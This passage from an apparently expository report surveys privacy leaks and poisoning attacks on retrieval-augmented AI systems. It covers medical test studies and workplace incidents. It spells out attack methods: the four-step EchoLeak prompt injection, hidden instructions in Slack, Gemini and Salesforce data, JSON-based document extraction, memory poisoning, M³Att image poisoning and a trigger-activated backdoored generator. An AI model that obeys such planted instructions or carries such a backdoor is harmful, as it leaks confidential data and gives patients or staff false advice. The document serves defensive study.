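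He could also use IA, the question-based attack described in Xu and colleagues' survey, and ask ordinary questions that can be answered only from the letter. Naseh and colleagues, who published IA in 2025, reported that 30 questions per document were enough to infer whether it was stored. When set to wrongly flag 1% of absent documents as stored, IA correctly identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier attacks.

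Some documents are much harder to test for than others. A leaflet with standard advice on paracetamol will resemble the system's answers whether or not it is in the collection, because the same advice was in the model's training data. A near-identical letter about the same patient could also supply the missing details. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an attack that tries to correct for this by comparing the target system with a reference RAG system. The survey also reports that membership inference becomes significantly stronger if the attacker can see the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

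Even an accurate attack can give mostly false alarms if few of the tested documents are in the collection. Let π be the share that are, TPR the true-positive rate (the share of stored documents that the attack flags) and FPR the false-positive rate (the share of absent documents that it flags). The probability that a flagged document is really there is

P(stored | flagged) = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

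Suppose an attack tests whether medical letters are in the collection used by a clinic's assistant, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 10,000 letters are tested and 1% are in the collection, the attack correctly flags 90 of those 100 but also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged letters, about 15%, are in the collection. If half of the 10,000 letters are in the collection, the attack flags 4,500 correctly and 250 wrongly, so about 95% of the flagged letters are in it.

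In the first case, lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would raise the probability from 15% to 48%, so a result at a low false-positive rate is more informative than overall accuracy. The 15% probability is little comfort to the people concerned, since the attacker might believe that 495 people who have never visited the clinic are its patients.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Mu and colleagues identify embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs text from its embedding, as one of three especially severe threats to RAG systems, along with poisoning and adversarial attacks on the retriever. An organisation may still treat a vector database as less sensitive than the documents because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

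The best-known method for recovering text from a stolen embedding is Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. It starts with a guess at the text, computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the stolen one. A trained model then revises the guess to bring the two embeddings closer, and the process repeats. Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts, and also recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

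Passages in a RAG system are usually longer than 32 tokens, and exact recovery becomes harder as the text gets longer, but a partial reconstruction could still reveal a name and a diagnosis. The attacker must also be able to run the embedding model the organisation used, which is easy if it is a popular public one.

In 2025, Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which removes that last requirement by translating embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model that the attacker has. It learns the translation from the overall arrangement of the two sets of embeddings, so the attacker doesn't need any text embedded by both models. This works because different models tend to arrange texts in similar ways. The translated embeddings contained enough information to classify documents and infer some of their attributes, a weaker result than Vec2Text's exact recovery. Keeping the embedding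 model secret therefore gives only limited protection.

Many vector databases store each passage's text beside its embedding, so a thief who copies the whole database can read the text without inverting the embeddings. Inversion matters most when an organisation keeps the text elsewhere, or sends only the embeddings to an outside company, believing that nobody can read them.

### Logs, caches, citations and links

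RAG systems can also leak private documents through their logs, caches and citations. These risks follow from how the systems store and reuse text. Xu and colleagues' survey describes 16 attack studies on private knowledge, but judging by those descriptions, none focuses on these routes, so there are few figures for them.

A company may log every question along with the passages retrieved for it to help engineers investigate bad answers. Over time, the log becomes a second copy of much of the knowledge base, often without the original files' access restrictions. An engineer who could not open a personnel file might find most of it in the log.

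Caches can also leak private information. A system may store an answer and reuse it for similar questions to save time and money. If a manager asks about planned redundancies and an employee later asks the same thing, the employee could receive the manager's answer unless the system checks permissions again. An outdated index can also retain content from a document after the document is deleted. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* cites a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

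Citations can disclose information even when the answer is harmless. A link to a file called "Proposed closure of the Leeds office" reveals the proposal even to someone who cannot open the file.

Some systems store documents as a graph of short, linked facts. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that this format leaked more sensitive information per token than ordinary passages, because it keeps the facts and drops the surrounding text. The links can also lead from records a user is allowed to see to restricted ones. For example, a receptionist might be allowed to see that a patient has an appointment with a certain doctor. If the graph links that doctor to a cancer clinic, a system that follows the link could reveal why the patient is coming, even without showing the medical notes.

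The generator itself can leak documents. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which an organisation installs a language model that an attacker has tampered with. The model answers normally until a question contains a secret trigger, then outputs the retrieved documents in encoded form. The encoding is meant to get past filters that would easily detect word-for-word copies, while keeping the details that paraphrases lose.

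### Can retrieval protect training data?

A language model can also leak text it memorised in training, and Zeng and colleagues found that retrieval can reduce this. They used GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. In one test, they gave it 5,000 prompts designed to draw out email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses. In another, they gave it the openings of 1,000 training texts and counted how many it continued almost word for word.

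| Material added to the prompt | Personal details leaked from training data | Training texts continued | Personal details leaked from retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | 213 | – |
| An instruction to protect private data | 283 | 203 | – |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 18 | 34 | 3 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 7 | 70 | 0 |
| Retrieved emails from another organisation | 42 | 33 | 151 |

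The counts of personal details in the table are totals for all three types. Retrieval reduced leakage from training data far more than the protective instruction did, probably because the model relied more on the retrieved text and less on its memory. But when the model retrieved text from a collection of emails, it leaked 151 personal details from those emails instead. The benefit therefore depends on the knowledge base containing little private information, which is rarely true of a hospital's patient notes or a company's mail. The experiment used one small model, so it does not show how large the effect would be in current models.

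## What has been tested in medicine?

Researchers have tested poisoning and leakage on medical textbooks, research abstracts, health websites, X-ray archives and published case reports. The experiments measure how readily retrievers return a planted text, how often models repeat it and, in a few cases, how badly the answer could hurt a patient. All of them used test systems, not assistants that clinicians use to treat patients.

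### Planting text in medical libraries

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted false and private material in three collections: about 126,000 textbook passages, 301,000 passages from the clinical reference work StatPearls, and 2 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They tested each collection with three retrievers, five sets of exam and research questions, and five kinds of planted material, for 225 combinations in all. The planted material included invented personal details, invented diagnoses and false answers to general-knowledge questions.

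The attack placed this material after a copy of the target question and succeeded if the retriever ranked the combined text first or second. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. They were highest for MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, at 95% to 100% with every retriever and collection, and lowest for BioASQ, a set of research questions, at 58% to 64% with the general-purpose retriever Contriever. Xian and colleagues suggest that this is because added text changes the meaning of a long question less than that of a short one. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the success rate stayed at about 80% in most cases.

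The planted material did not have to be about the question at all. Xian and colleagues explain this with a property of embeddings. If q is the question and p is a text with little in common with it, then

E(q ⊕ p) ≈ E(q) + v, where v · E(q) ≈ 0

The added text moves the embedding at right angles to the question, so

E(q) · E(q ⊕ p) ≈ E(q) · E(q)

The planted document therefore scores almost as high as the question would score against itself. The top five genuine documents scored much lower, averaging 15% to 28% of the question's score against itself with Contriever and 45% to 69% with MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text.

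The researchers tested only retrieval, not what a model would answer. An attacker must already have the personal details to plant them, so they do not measure leakage in the usual sense. The harm would come from an assistant passing the details on to other people. The paper does not explain why many of the figures for StatPearls and PubMed are identical to two decimal places, which is surprising for collections of such different sizes.

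Xian and colleagues argue that an attacker could plant text in PubMed because it is publicly accessible, but adding an abstract normally requires a journal to publish the paper. The attack is more plausible against a hospital's own index, which may take in documents from many people.

### Ordinary misinformation and deliberate falsehoods

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave six models a health question together with one document. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. They compared real web pages, which human assessors had already labelled as helpful or harmful for each question, with documents that a language model had written to mislead. The table shows how often two of the models reached the medically correct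 conclusion when the question was neutrally worded.

| Document given to the model | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased by a model | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
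| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| New text arguing for the wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

A real web page with bad advice halved GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions, even though the page was not written to attack an AI system. A text written from scratch to support the wrong answer almost eliminated correct answers. When a model paraphrased a harmful page, the result was less misleading than the original, perhaps because the model softened some of the claims. Machine-written text is therefore not always more dangerous than human misinformation.

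The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than false claims about other treatments. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated their safety training on COVID-19 because misinformation about it was widespread. If so, testing a model on well-known controversies is a poor way to predict how it will handle claims about obscure remedies.

Accuracy also depends on how a question is worded. Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the question assumed the wrong answer, for example by saying that a doctor had recommended a treatment that does not work. Adding one helpful document raised it to 93.0%.

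The test is severe because the model receives only one document, so nothing contradicts the falsehood. Accuracy was higher when the retrieved material also included helpful documents. The test also used few questions, and another language model, rather than a clinician, decided which conclusion each answer supported.

### How dangerous are the wrong answers?

A wrong insulin dose can do far more harm than wrong advice about a vitamin, so *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) grades each answer from 0 to 4 for the clinical harm it could cause. In some of its 9,697 cases, a retrieved document, such as a supposed guideline update, contains instructions meant to make the model give unsafe advice. The study tested 13 models, all open and several generations old. The table shows the results for six of them with no added defence.

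| Model | Severe harm (grade 3 or 4) | Moderate or severe harm (grade 2 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B (medical) | 64.1% | 92.2% |

Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B look equally unsafe when judged by ordinary attack success rate, but Llama produced severe errors far more often. Lee and colleagues found that moderate failures often involved the framing, citations or format of an answer rather than advice that someone could act on. All six medically trained models had a higher rate of severe harm than every general model except Llama-3.1-70B.

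The percentages come from a test set of only 64 poisoned documents, so Qwen-2.5-32B's 1.6% represents a single answer. Another language model graded the answers, and its output was unreadable in 27% of judgements across the attack tests. Lee and colleagues counted all of those as harmful to be cautious, which may inflate the rates for some models.

Two clinicians separately graded 300 of the answers and agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the harm was severe. This shows that clinicians can apply the scale consistently, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the automatic judge agrees with clinicians. When a different model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged the same answers, it ranked the 13 models in a similar order, but a smaller Qwen model produced a noticeably different ranking for poisoned documents.

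One defence was to tell the model to give its original instructions priority over retrieved text. With this defence, the number of severe answers fell from five to one for Qwen-2.5-72B but rose from 41 to 46 for MMed-Llama-3-8B.

The benchmark measures harm after the system has retrieved a poisoned document. It does not estimate how often a system would retrieve one, so 37.5% is not the chance that a hospital's assistant will give dangerous advice.

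### Poisoned X-rays

Some medical systems search for images as well as text. Such a system can take a patient's chest X-ray and find similar ones with their reports, which the model uses to answer a question about the patient. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, introduced MedThreatRAG, which poisons collections of X-rays and reports by adding false reports, artificial X-rays, or images paired with contradictory reports. They assume that the attacker cannot open the database but can contribute to its regular updates.

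The next table shows F1 scores on two archives of chest X-rays. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of real positives it finds. The last two columns show scores under attacks that combine text and images, at two levels of poisoning.

| Model and archive | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | 15% poisoning | 35% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
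| LLaVA-Med-1.5, IU-Xray | 58.0 | 79.0 | 59.3 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, MIMIC-CXR | 88.4 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-VL, IU-Xray | 53.6 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR | 75.5 | 86.0 | 78.3 | 68.2 |

At the 35% poisoning level, three of the four systems did worse than the same model without retrieval. But that is a very large proportion compared with PoisonedRAG's five passages among millions. The paper concludes that even one poisoned entry can steer an answer, although its tables include results only for 15% and 35%.

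Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set themselves a harder task. Their attack, M³Att, does not require the attacker to know the question or the patient's image. It exploits the fact that chest X-rays look much alike and so form dense groups of embeddings:

1. The attacker obtains a sample of images like those in the collection and sorts their embeddings into 40 groups.
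2. For each group, the attacker averages the embeddings of the 50 images nearest the centre. This average, μ, stands in for the unknown images that users will submit.
3. The attacker picks a suitable image x for each group and changes its pixels slightly, to solve

maximise over x′: sim(E(x′), μ), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 16/255 for every pixel i

Each pixel's brightness may change by at most about 6% of the full range. The altered image still looks like an ordinary X-ray, but the retriever returns it for many different patients. The 40 images made up less than 1% of each collection.

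The attacker also rewrites the report attached to each image. Yang and colleagues argue that models often correct or reject a crude medical error because it conflicts with what they learned in training. M³Att therefore makes changes that a doctor might consider a matter of judgement. It changes an "acute" finding to "chronic", viral pneumonia to pulmonary oedema (which can look similar on an X-ray), or an immediate scan to a follow-up in six months.

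On average, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% across five models and five datasets, compared with clean retrieval. This average includes many questions for which the system never retrieved a poisoned image. When it did retrieve one, the effect was much larger, as the results for GPT-5 show. On the scoring scale, 0 means guessing and 100 means every answer is right.

| Task for GPT-5 | Clean retrieval | Attack, all questions | Attack, only where retrieval was poisoned |
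|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 73.2 | 63.5–66.7 | 50.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions, MIMIC-CXR | 81.2 | 70.3–72.3 | 44.4 |
| Classifying bowel tissue, CRC100k | 92.0 | 68.6–77.4 | 0.0 |

The ranges cover two retrievers. The last column may overstate the effect of the false reports, because the questions for which the attack reached the model could also be harder than average. The system also gave the model only the most similar entry, so a poisoned report never appeared alongside other entries.

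The evidence that subtle errors work better than crude ones is only suggestive, because it compares two complete attacks rather than a subtle and a crude version of the same error. When poisoned material reached GPT-5, the model scored 50.0 on the yes/no questions under M³Att and 58.5 under an older attack designed for text. Amirshahi and colleagues' results also suggest that blunt falsehoods can succeed when the model knows little about the subject, and even a radiologist may be uncertain of the right answer for a borderline X-ray.

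### When a useful answer reveals too much

In the medical privacy experiments described earlier, attackers tried to extract stored text. An assistant can also reveal too much when it answers a reasonable question. Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from published case reports in *MedPriv-Bench*. One language model added sensitive facts to each patient's history, such as drug use, suicidal thoughts or homelessness. Another wrote a clinical question that the assistant could answer better by using those facts.

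In one example, a patient who lives in a car has no refrigerator for an injected medicine, so a useful discharge plan must deal with storage. The assistant can advise the reader to arrange proper storage or state that the patient is homeless. Guan and colleagues count the second answer as a leak, even if it omits the patient's name, because several such details together could identify someone.

The paper reports tests of nine models on 738 cases, but its main results list only eight models. The table shows some of these results, with usefulness scored from 0 to 5.

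| Model and protection | Usefulness | Answers revealing at least one planted fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, none | 4.89 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano, privacy instruction | 4.88 | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, instruction and 100-word limit | 4.53 | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 4.54 | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3.6, privacy instruction | 4.48 | 85.6% |
| Med42-v2-8B (medical), none | 3.87 | 85.5% |
| Med42-v2-8B, local differential privacy | 3.03 | 31.3% |
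| Med42-v2-8B, fine-tuning | 4.25 | 50.5% |

An instruction to protect privacy reduced leakage in some models but not in Qwen 3.6. It worked best on details such as a patient's public position, and less well on mental health and social circumstances, which are harder to separate from the advice. Local differential privacy, which here randomly replaces some of the words the model generates, reduced leakage most for Med42 but made the answers much less useful.

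Fine-tuning improved both measures. However, the training examples came from the same benchmark, so Med42 may partly have learned how to score well on it, and the gain could be smaller with a hospital's own records.

The simplest measure, a 100-word limit on answers, reduced leaks from 54.6% to 14.8% with a modest loss of usefulness. Guan and colleagues tested it on only one model, which normally wrote very long answers. A short answer could also omit a warning that matters to a particular patient, and the average score might not reflect that omission.

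In a sample of 350 answers, the automatic detector overcounted leaks, finding them in 63.7% of answers, while nursing research students found them in 47.3%. For GPT-5-nano, it undercounted them, finding 28% where the students found 41%, probably because it examined long answers in separate pieces. The word limit may therefore help more than the table suggests.

The benchmark also does not distinguish between readers. A nurse arranging the discharge may need to know that the patient lives in a car, while a receptionist booking the next appointment probably doesn't.

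### Contamination without an attacker

Medical collections can also contain false or outdated material that nobody planted. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) includes outdated guidelines in its test set of poisoned medical evidence, with 660 generated examples of plausible-sounding advice that newer guidance has replaced. A model would face the same problem if a hospital forgot to delete an old file.

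An outdated guideline is hard to recognize from its text, because every sentence may have been correct when it was written. The system needs the guideline's date and a record of which document replaced it. A newer date alone is not enough, since an attacker can falsify it and a recent document may cover a different group of patients.

Retracted papers present a similar problem. A journal may retract a paper after a hospital has copied it into its index, and the copy does not update automatically. The system could find such copies by regularly checking its papers' identifiers against a list of retractions. This check would miss a review article that repeats the retracted result, unless the system also traced claims back to their sources.

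Errors in patient notes can multiply when clinicians copy text from one visit to the next. If a doctor wrongly records a penicillin allergy and colleagues copy the entry into nine later notes, the retriever may return five of those notes, and the model may treat one mistake as agreement among five doctors. An edit history could reveal the copying, but not whether the first entry was an honest mistake, a patient's false report or a deliberate change.

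Machine-written articles are harder to classify because a language model can produce an accurate summary, an accidental error or deliberate propaganda in the same style. Detecting that a machine wrote the text would not show which of these it is. Checking the claims against a trusted source is more useful, but it will fail if that source is outdated.

Some attacks leave traces that ordinary contamination would not. Xian and colleagues planted documents that each begin with a user's question, and their detector, which looks for unusual embeddings, caught nearly all of them. The detector needs a set of clean documents for the questions the hospital wants to protect. Its threshold also flags about 5% of that clean set. If that rate held across the 126,000 textbook passages, there would be roughly 6,300 false alarms.

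Better attacks are harder to detect. M³Att's poisoned entries passed three filters, which checked for unusual images, unusual text and mismatches between the two, and the attack remained almost as successful. Xu and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of defences that rely on poisoned entries looking abnormal. An outdated guideline would probably pass such filters too, because it was once a normal part of the collection.

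A hospital should remove or correct a false document whatever its origin, but the origin affects what to do next. If a clinician made a copying error, staff need to check the patient's other notes. If somebody planted the document, staff need to check everything else that the same account added.

### From test questions to patient care

Much of this evidence comes from exam-style questions. Xian and colleagues took their questions from medical exams and research datasets, and Lee and colleagues adapted theirs from the same kinds of sources. Such questions usually contain all the relevant facts and have one correct answer. When treating a patient, a clinician may have an incomplete history, ask several follow-up questions and change the plan when new results arrive.

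The other experiments are closer to practice in some respects. Amirshahi and colleagues paired questions the public might ask with real web pages. The X-ray studies used real images, but most of their questions had known answers. Language models, rather than radiologists, graded the full written reports in the M³Att study. Guan and colleagues used real case histories with invented secrets. None of these studies measured whether a clinician followed a poisoned answer or whether a patient came to harm.

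A model trained on poisoned data can also do well on exams. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful responses rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. Routine tests can likewise miss narrowly targeted poisoning of a knowledge base.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide to clinical oversight, describes instructions hidden in web pages or clinical notes as often a more pressing threat to tools already in use than training-data poisoning. This is a judgement about risk, not a count of incidents. The experiments cannot show whether, or how often, anyone has poisoned a clinical assistant in use. An incident could also be hard to recognise, since staff who found a wrong dose would probably suspect a model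 error or an old file first.

Clinicians' checks should reduce the risk, but more for crude errors than for subtle ones. As an invented example, suppose an assistant gives 100 false answers, 80 with crude errors and 20 with subtle ones. If clinicians catch 95% of the crude errors and 40% of the subtle ones, they will miss 4 crude errors and 12 subtle ones. Checking would then remove most of the false answers but leave most of the subtle ones, which are the kind an M³Att-style attacker would choose.

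A doctor who checks an answer by following the assistant's citation may not catch the error, because the citation may lead to the poisoned guideline, which supports the answer. Comparing the answer with a separately maintained guideline would be an independent check, but it takes time that the assistant was supposed to save. A patient who uses a public health assistant at home may have no clinician to check the answer.

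## What has happened in companies and banks?

Security researchers have extracted private data from several workplace AI assistants, and vendors have fixed many of the flaws. Assistants have also exposed confidential files by accident. Documented attacks by criminals or governments are rarer, and the best-known ones did not involve planting a document in a company's private knowledge base.

These three kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A demonstration on a real product proves that an attack can work, but not that anyone has used it to cause harm. An accident exposes real data, but does not show whether an attacker could have caused the same failure on purpose. Only an actual attack shows that someone had both the motive and the means.

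### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. An attacker needed only an employee's email address, and the employee did not have to click on anything. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker emails the employee. The message contains instructions for the model but words them as advice to a human reader and never mentions AI, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.
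2. The email becomes part of what Copilot searches. The attacker can't know what the employee will ask, so the text covers many workplace subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave. At least one passage is then likely to lie close to a future question. Aim Labs called this "RAG spraying".
3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. The retriever returns a passage from the email along with internal documents. The model follows the planted instructions and writes the most sensitive information it has received into the web address of an image.
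4. The employee's browser tries to load the image and, in doing so, sends the whole address, including the stolen text, to a server.

Two safeguards should have blocked the last two steps. Copilot removed external links from its answers but missed links written in a less common format. The web page loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included Microsoft services that the researchers could use to forward the request to their own server.

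The problem was that a stranger's email could determine what Copilot did with the confidential text beside it. Copilot's access controls did not fail, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal documents.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and listed it as CVE-2025-32711. About five months after Aim Labs first reported the flaw, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, but outsiders cannot easily check this because Microsoft holds the relevant logs.

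The main objection to laboratory poisoning studies is that they assume the attacker's document is already in the index. EchoLeak avoids this objection because an ordinary email was enough to put the document there. Aim Labs proved that the whole attack chain could work, but did not measure how often employees' questions would retrieve such an email.

### Slack, Google, Salesforce and a false sales report

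The security company PromptArmor had reported a similar attack on Slack AI in August 2024, but it required an account in the victim's workspace. The attacker posts instructions in a public channel that the victim has never joined. The victim keeps a secret key in a private channel and later asks Slack AI for it. The assistant retrieves both messages and, following the instructions, hides the key in a link disguised as a prompt to log in again. If the victim clicks the link, the attacker receives the key.

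Slack first replied that all members of a workspace are meant to be able to search its public channels, which was true but did not address how a public message could affect an answer containing private data. Slack later issued a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. PromptArmor also warned that Slack AI had recently begun to search uploaded files, so an outsider might get instructions in through a document that an employee downloaded and shared, though PromptArmor had not tested this.

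In December 2025, Noma Security described GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker could hide instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee made a routine search, the assistant retrieved the instructions, gathered other company data and sent it out through an image request, much as in EchoLeak. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise worked with its retrieval and indexing systems, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related search service.

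Noma had found another way to get at company data a few months earlier, in Salesforce's Agentforce. Many companies put a contact form on their website and store the replies as sales leads. An attacker could write instructions in the form, and the agent would follow them when an employee later asked about that lead. The agent could send data only to approved web addresses, but the registration of one had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5. Salesforce recovered the address and began enforcing a list of trusted destinations in September 2025.

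These four attacks all aimed to steal data. ConfusedPilot, which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin presented in 2024, also changed the answers that Microsoft 365 Copilot gave. In one example, an employee adds a document to a shared company folder that contains false sales figures and an instruction for Copilot to prefer that document to others. A manager who asks about sales then receives the false figures. The research also included the case mentioned earlier, in which Copilot revealed content from a deleted document.

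Much of the vendors' work on EchoLeak and the Salesforce flaw closed the routes that let data out. Those repairs are valuable, but they don't stop an employee who can edit a shared folder from putting a wrong number in it. Blocking outside images and links would not prevent this attack, because the false answer never has to leave the company.

### A support assistant that revealed its documents

Some demonstrations don't involve planted text. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab, in a test for an unnamed customer, extracted internal documents from a customer-support assistant by asking for its answers in a different format.

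The team made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 all failed. They asked the assistant about itself in various ways, including disguised requests, fake error reports and questions that combined a genuine enquiry with one about the system. The team then asked instead for answers as JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The first JSON request failed, but the second, attempt 131, produced a leak.

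For example, the assistant might normally answer a question about an insurance claim with a short explanation. When the user asked for raw data instead, it could return everything that its search tool had given the model. During the test, the assistant revealed retrieved documents with their metadata, internal procedures for support staff, the tools it could use and the output of its safety classifier. It never revealed its system prompt, which contains the designers' instructions to the model. A small script then collected the knowledge base one subject at a time.

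El Yadini attributes the leak to relying on instructions in the system prompt that dealt with users' requests. The request for JSON looked harmless, and nothing checked the answer before it reached the user. A company that tested only whether its assistant would reveal its system prompt would have concluded that the assistant was secure.

The customer's system was still in pre-production, so the leak caused no known harm to the public. To protect the customer's identity, the published examples come from a replica built around a fictional health insurer, with four internal procedures and GPT-4.1-mini as the model. The replica shows how the attack works, but not how often it worked on the original system. The customer has not responded publicly, as Microsoft and Slack did, so Quarkslab's account cannot be compared with the customer's.

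### Exposure without an attacker

The most common accidental exposure probably starts with a file that too many people can open. Suppose a manager saves a salary list in a folder that the whole company can read, and nobody notices for years because nobody knows where to look. An employee then asks the new assistant what people in similar jobs earn, and it finds the list in seconds. The assistant used only files the employee was allowed to open, but those permissions had been too broad from the start.

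Varonis, a data security company, examined 1,000 organisations for a 2025 report and found sensitive data exposed to AI tools in 99% of them. These organisations had files that an AI assistant could reveal, whether or not any had leaked. Varonis sells products that find and correct the file permissions behind such exposure, but the problem is plausible in almost any large organisation, since one badly shared folder would put it in the 99%.

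In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had led Copilot to summarise emails marked confidential, even where customers had set policies to prevent this. The error affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already allowed to see, but the policies were meant to keep those emails out of Copilot.

Many companies share the same online services, and a fault in one of these services can expose one customer's data to another. In May 2025, the work-management company Asana launched a connection that let AI assistants retrieve a customer's projects and tasks. A month later, it discovered a bug that could have shown some of that information to users at other organisations. About 1,000 customers were affected, and Asana took the connection offline for nearly two weeks. The fault was in the connection's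 access controls rather than in a search by embeddings, but either kind of fault could reveal a company's plans to a competitor.

Caches can fail in a similar way. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT's caching software let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The incident shows that the cache leaks described earlier are a practical concern, although it did not involve a knowledge base.

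A further risk is that customers who share a vector database may be able to learn about each other's documents without seeing them. SC Media warns, in an article produced with the security group OWASP, that this can happen even when login controls are in place. For example, if all customers' passages are ranked together, changes in the results could reveal that another company has added something on the same subject.

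In 2024, the security company Legit Security searched for vector databases that anyone could reach without a password, and found about 30 servers containing corporate or private data, including company emails, customers' personal details and financial records. In 2025, another security company, UpGuard, found an open database belonging to a small Russian chatbot company. One of the database's 341 document collections contained survey responses, including hundreds of email addresses, from creators who supplied designs to the graphics company Canva. Canva's own systems had not been breached.

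Both searches found individual cases and counted only databases visible to an outside scan, so they do not give a rate for all vector databases. An attacker who finds one of these databases does not need the extraction questions described earlier to read its documents, and may also be able to change them if the server accepts edits.

### Governments, criminals and marketers

The Pravda network is the best candidate for a case of large-scale poisoning by a government's supporters. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin claims and, by one estimate, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant to influence search engines and AI models.

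In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. In a later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate. They collected 416 answers from four chatbots, of which 5% repeated false claims and 8% mentioned a Pravda site.

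The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots usually cited the network when there was little reliable material on the subject. This fits the laboratory finding that planted passages do best where few correct documents compete with them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the citations reflect gaps in the available information more than successful manipulation. That distinction matters more for judging the network's intentions than for the person reading the answer.

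In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. They did not need to manipulate the language model, because the tokens already gave them access to the data.

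Some assistants save notes about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) explains how an attacker can plant a false fact or instruction in those notes. The assistant may use it weeks later, in a conversation with no visible connection to the attacker. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. Text from an untrusted website added an instruction to the assistant's memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to Rehberger's server. OpenAI stopped the app from sending data this way, but outside text could still add memories.

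Companies have since tried a milder version for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. The companies put them behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a pre-written request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the prompts concerned health or finance.

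This is the clearest evidence of memory poisoning in use, and marketers at legitimate businesses were apparently responsible. Microsoft counted the attempts but did not establish how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations because of it. A user who clicked a button to save time would have no obvious reason to connect it with the investment advice they received a month later.

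### What has been tested in finance?

There is less direct evidence from banks than from medicine. Much of the published work tests whether models answer questions about financial documents correctly when no attacker is interfering.

In 2023, the evaluation company Patronus AI introduced FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. On a sample of 150 questions, GPT-4 Turbo gave a wrong answer or none 81% of the time when it searched a single index of all the filings. With a separate index for each filing, it answered about half the questions correctly. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the comparison still illustrates how easily a system can retrieve the right kind of figure from the wrong company or year, because annual reports resemble one another.

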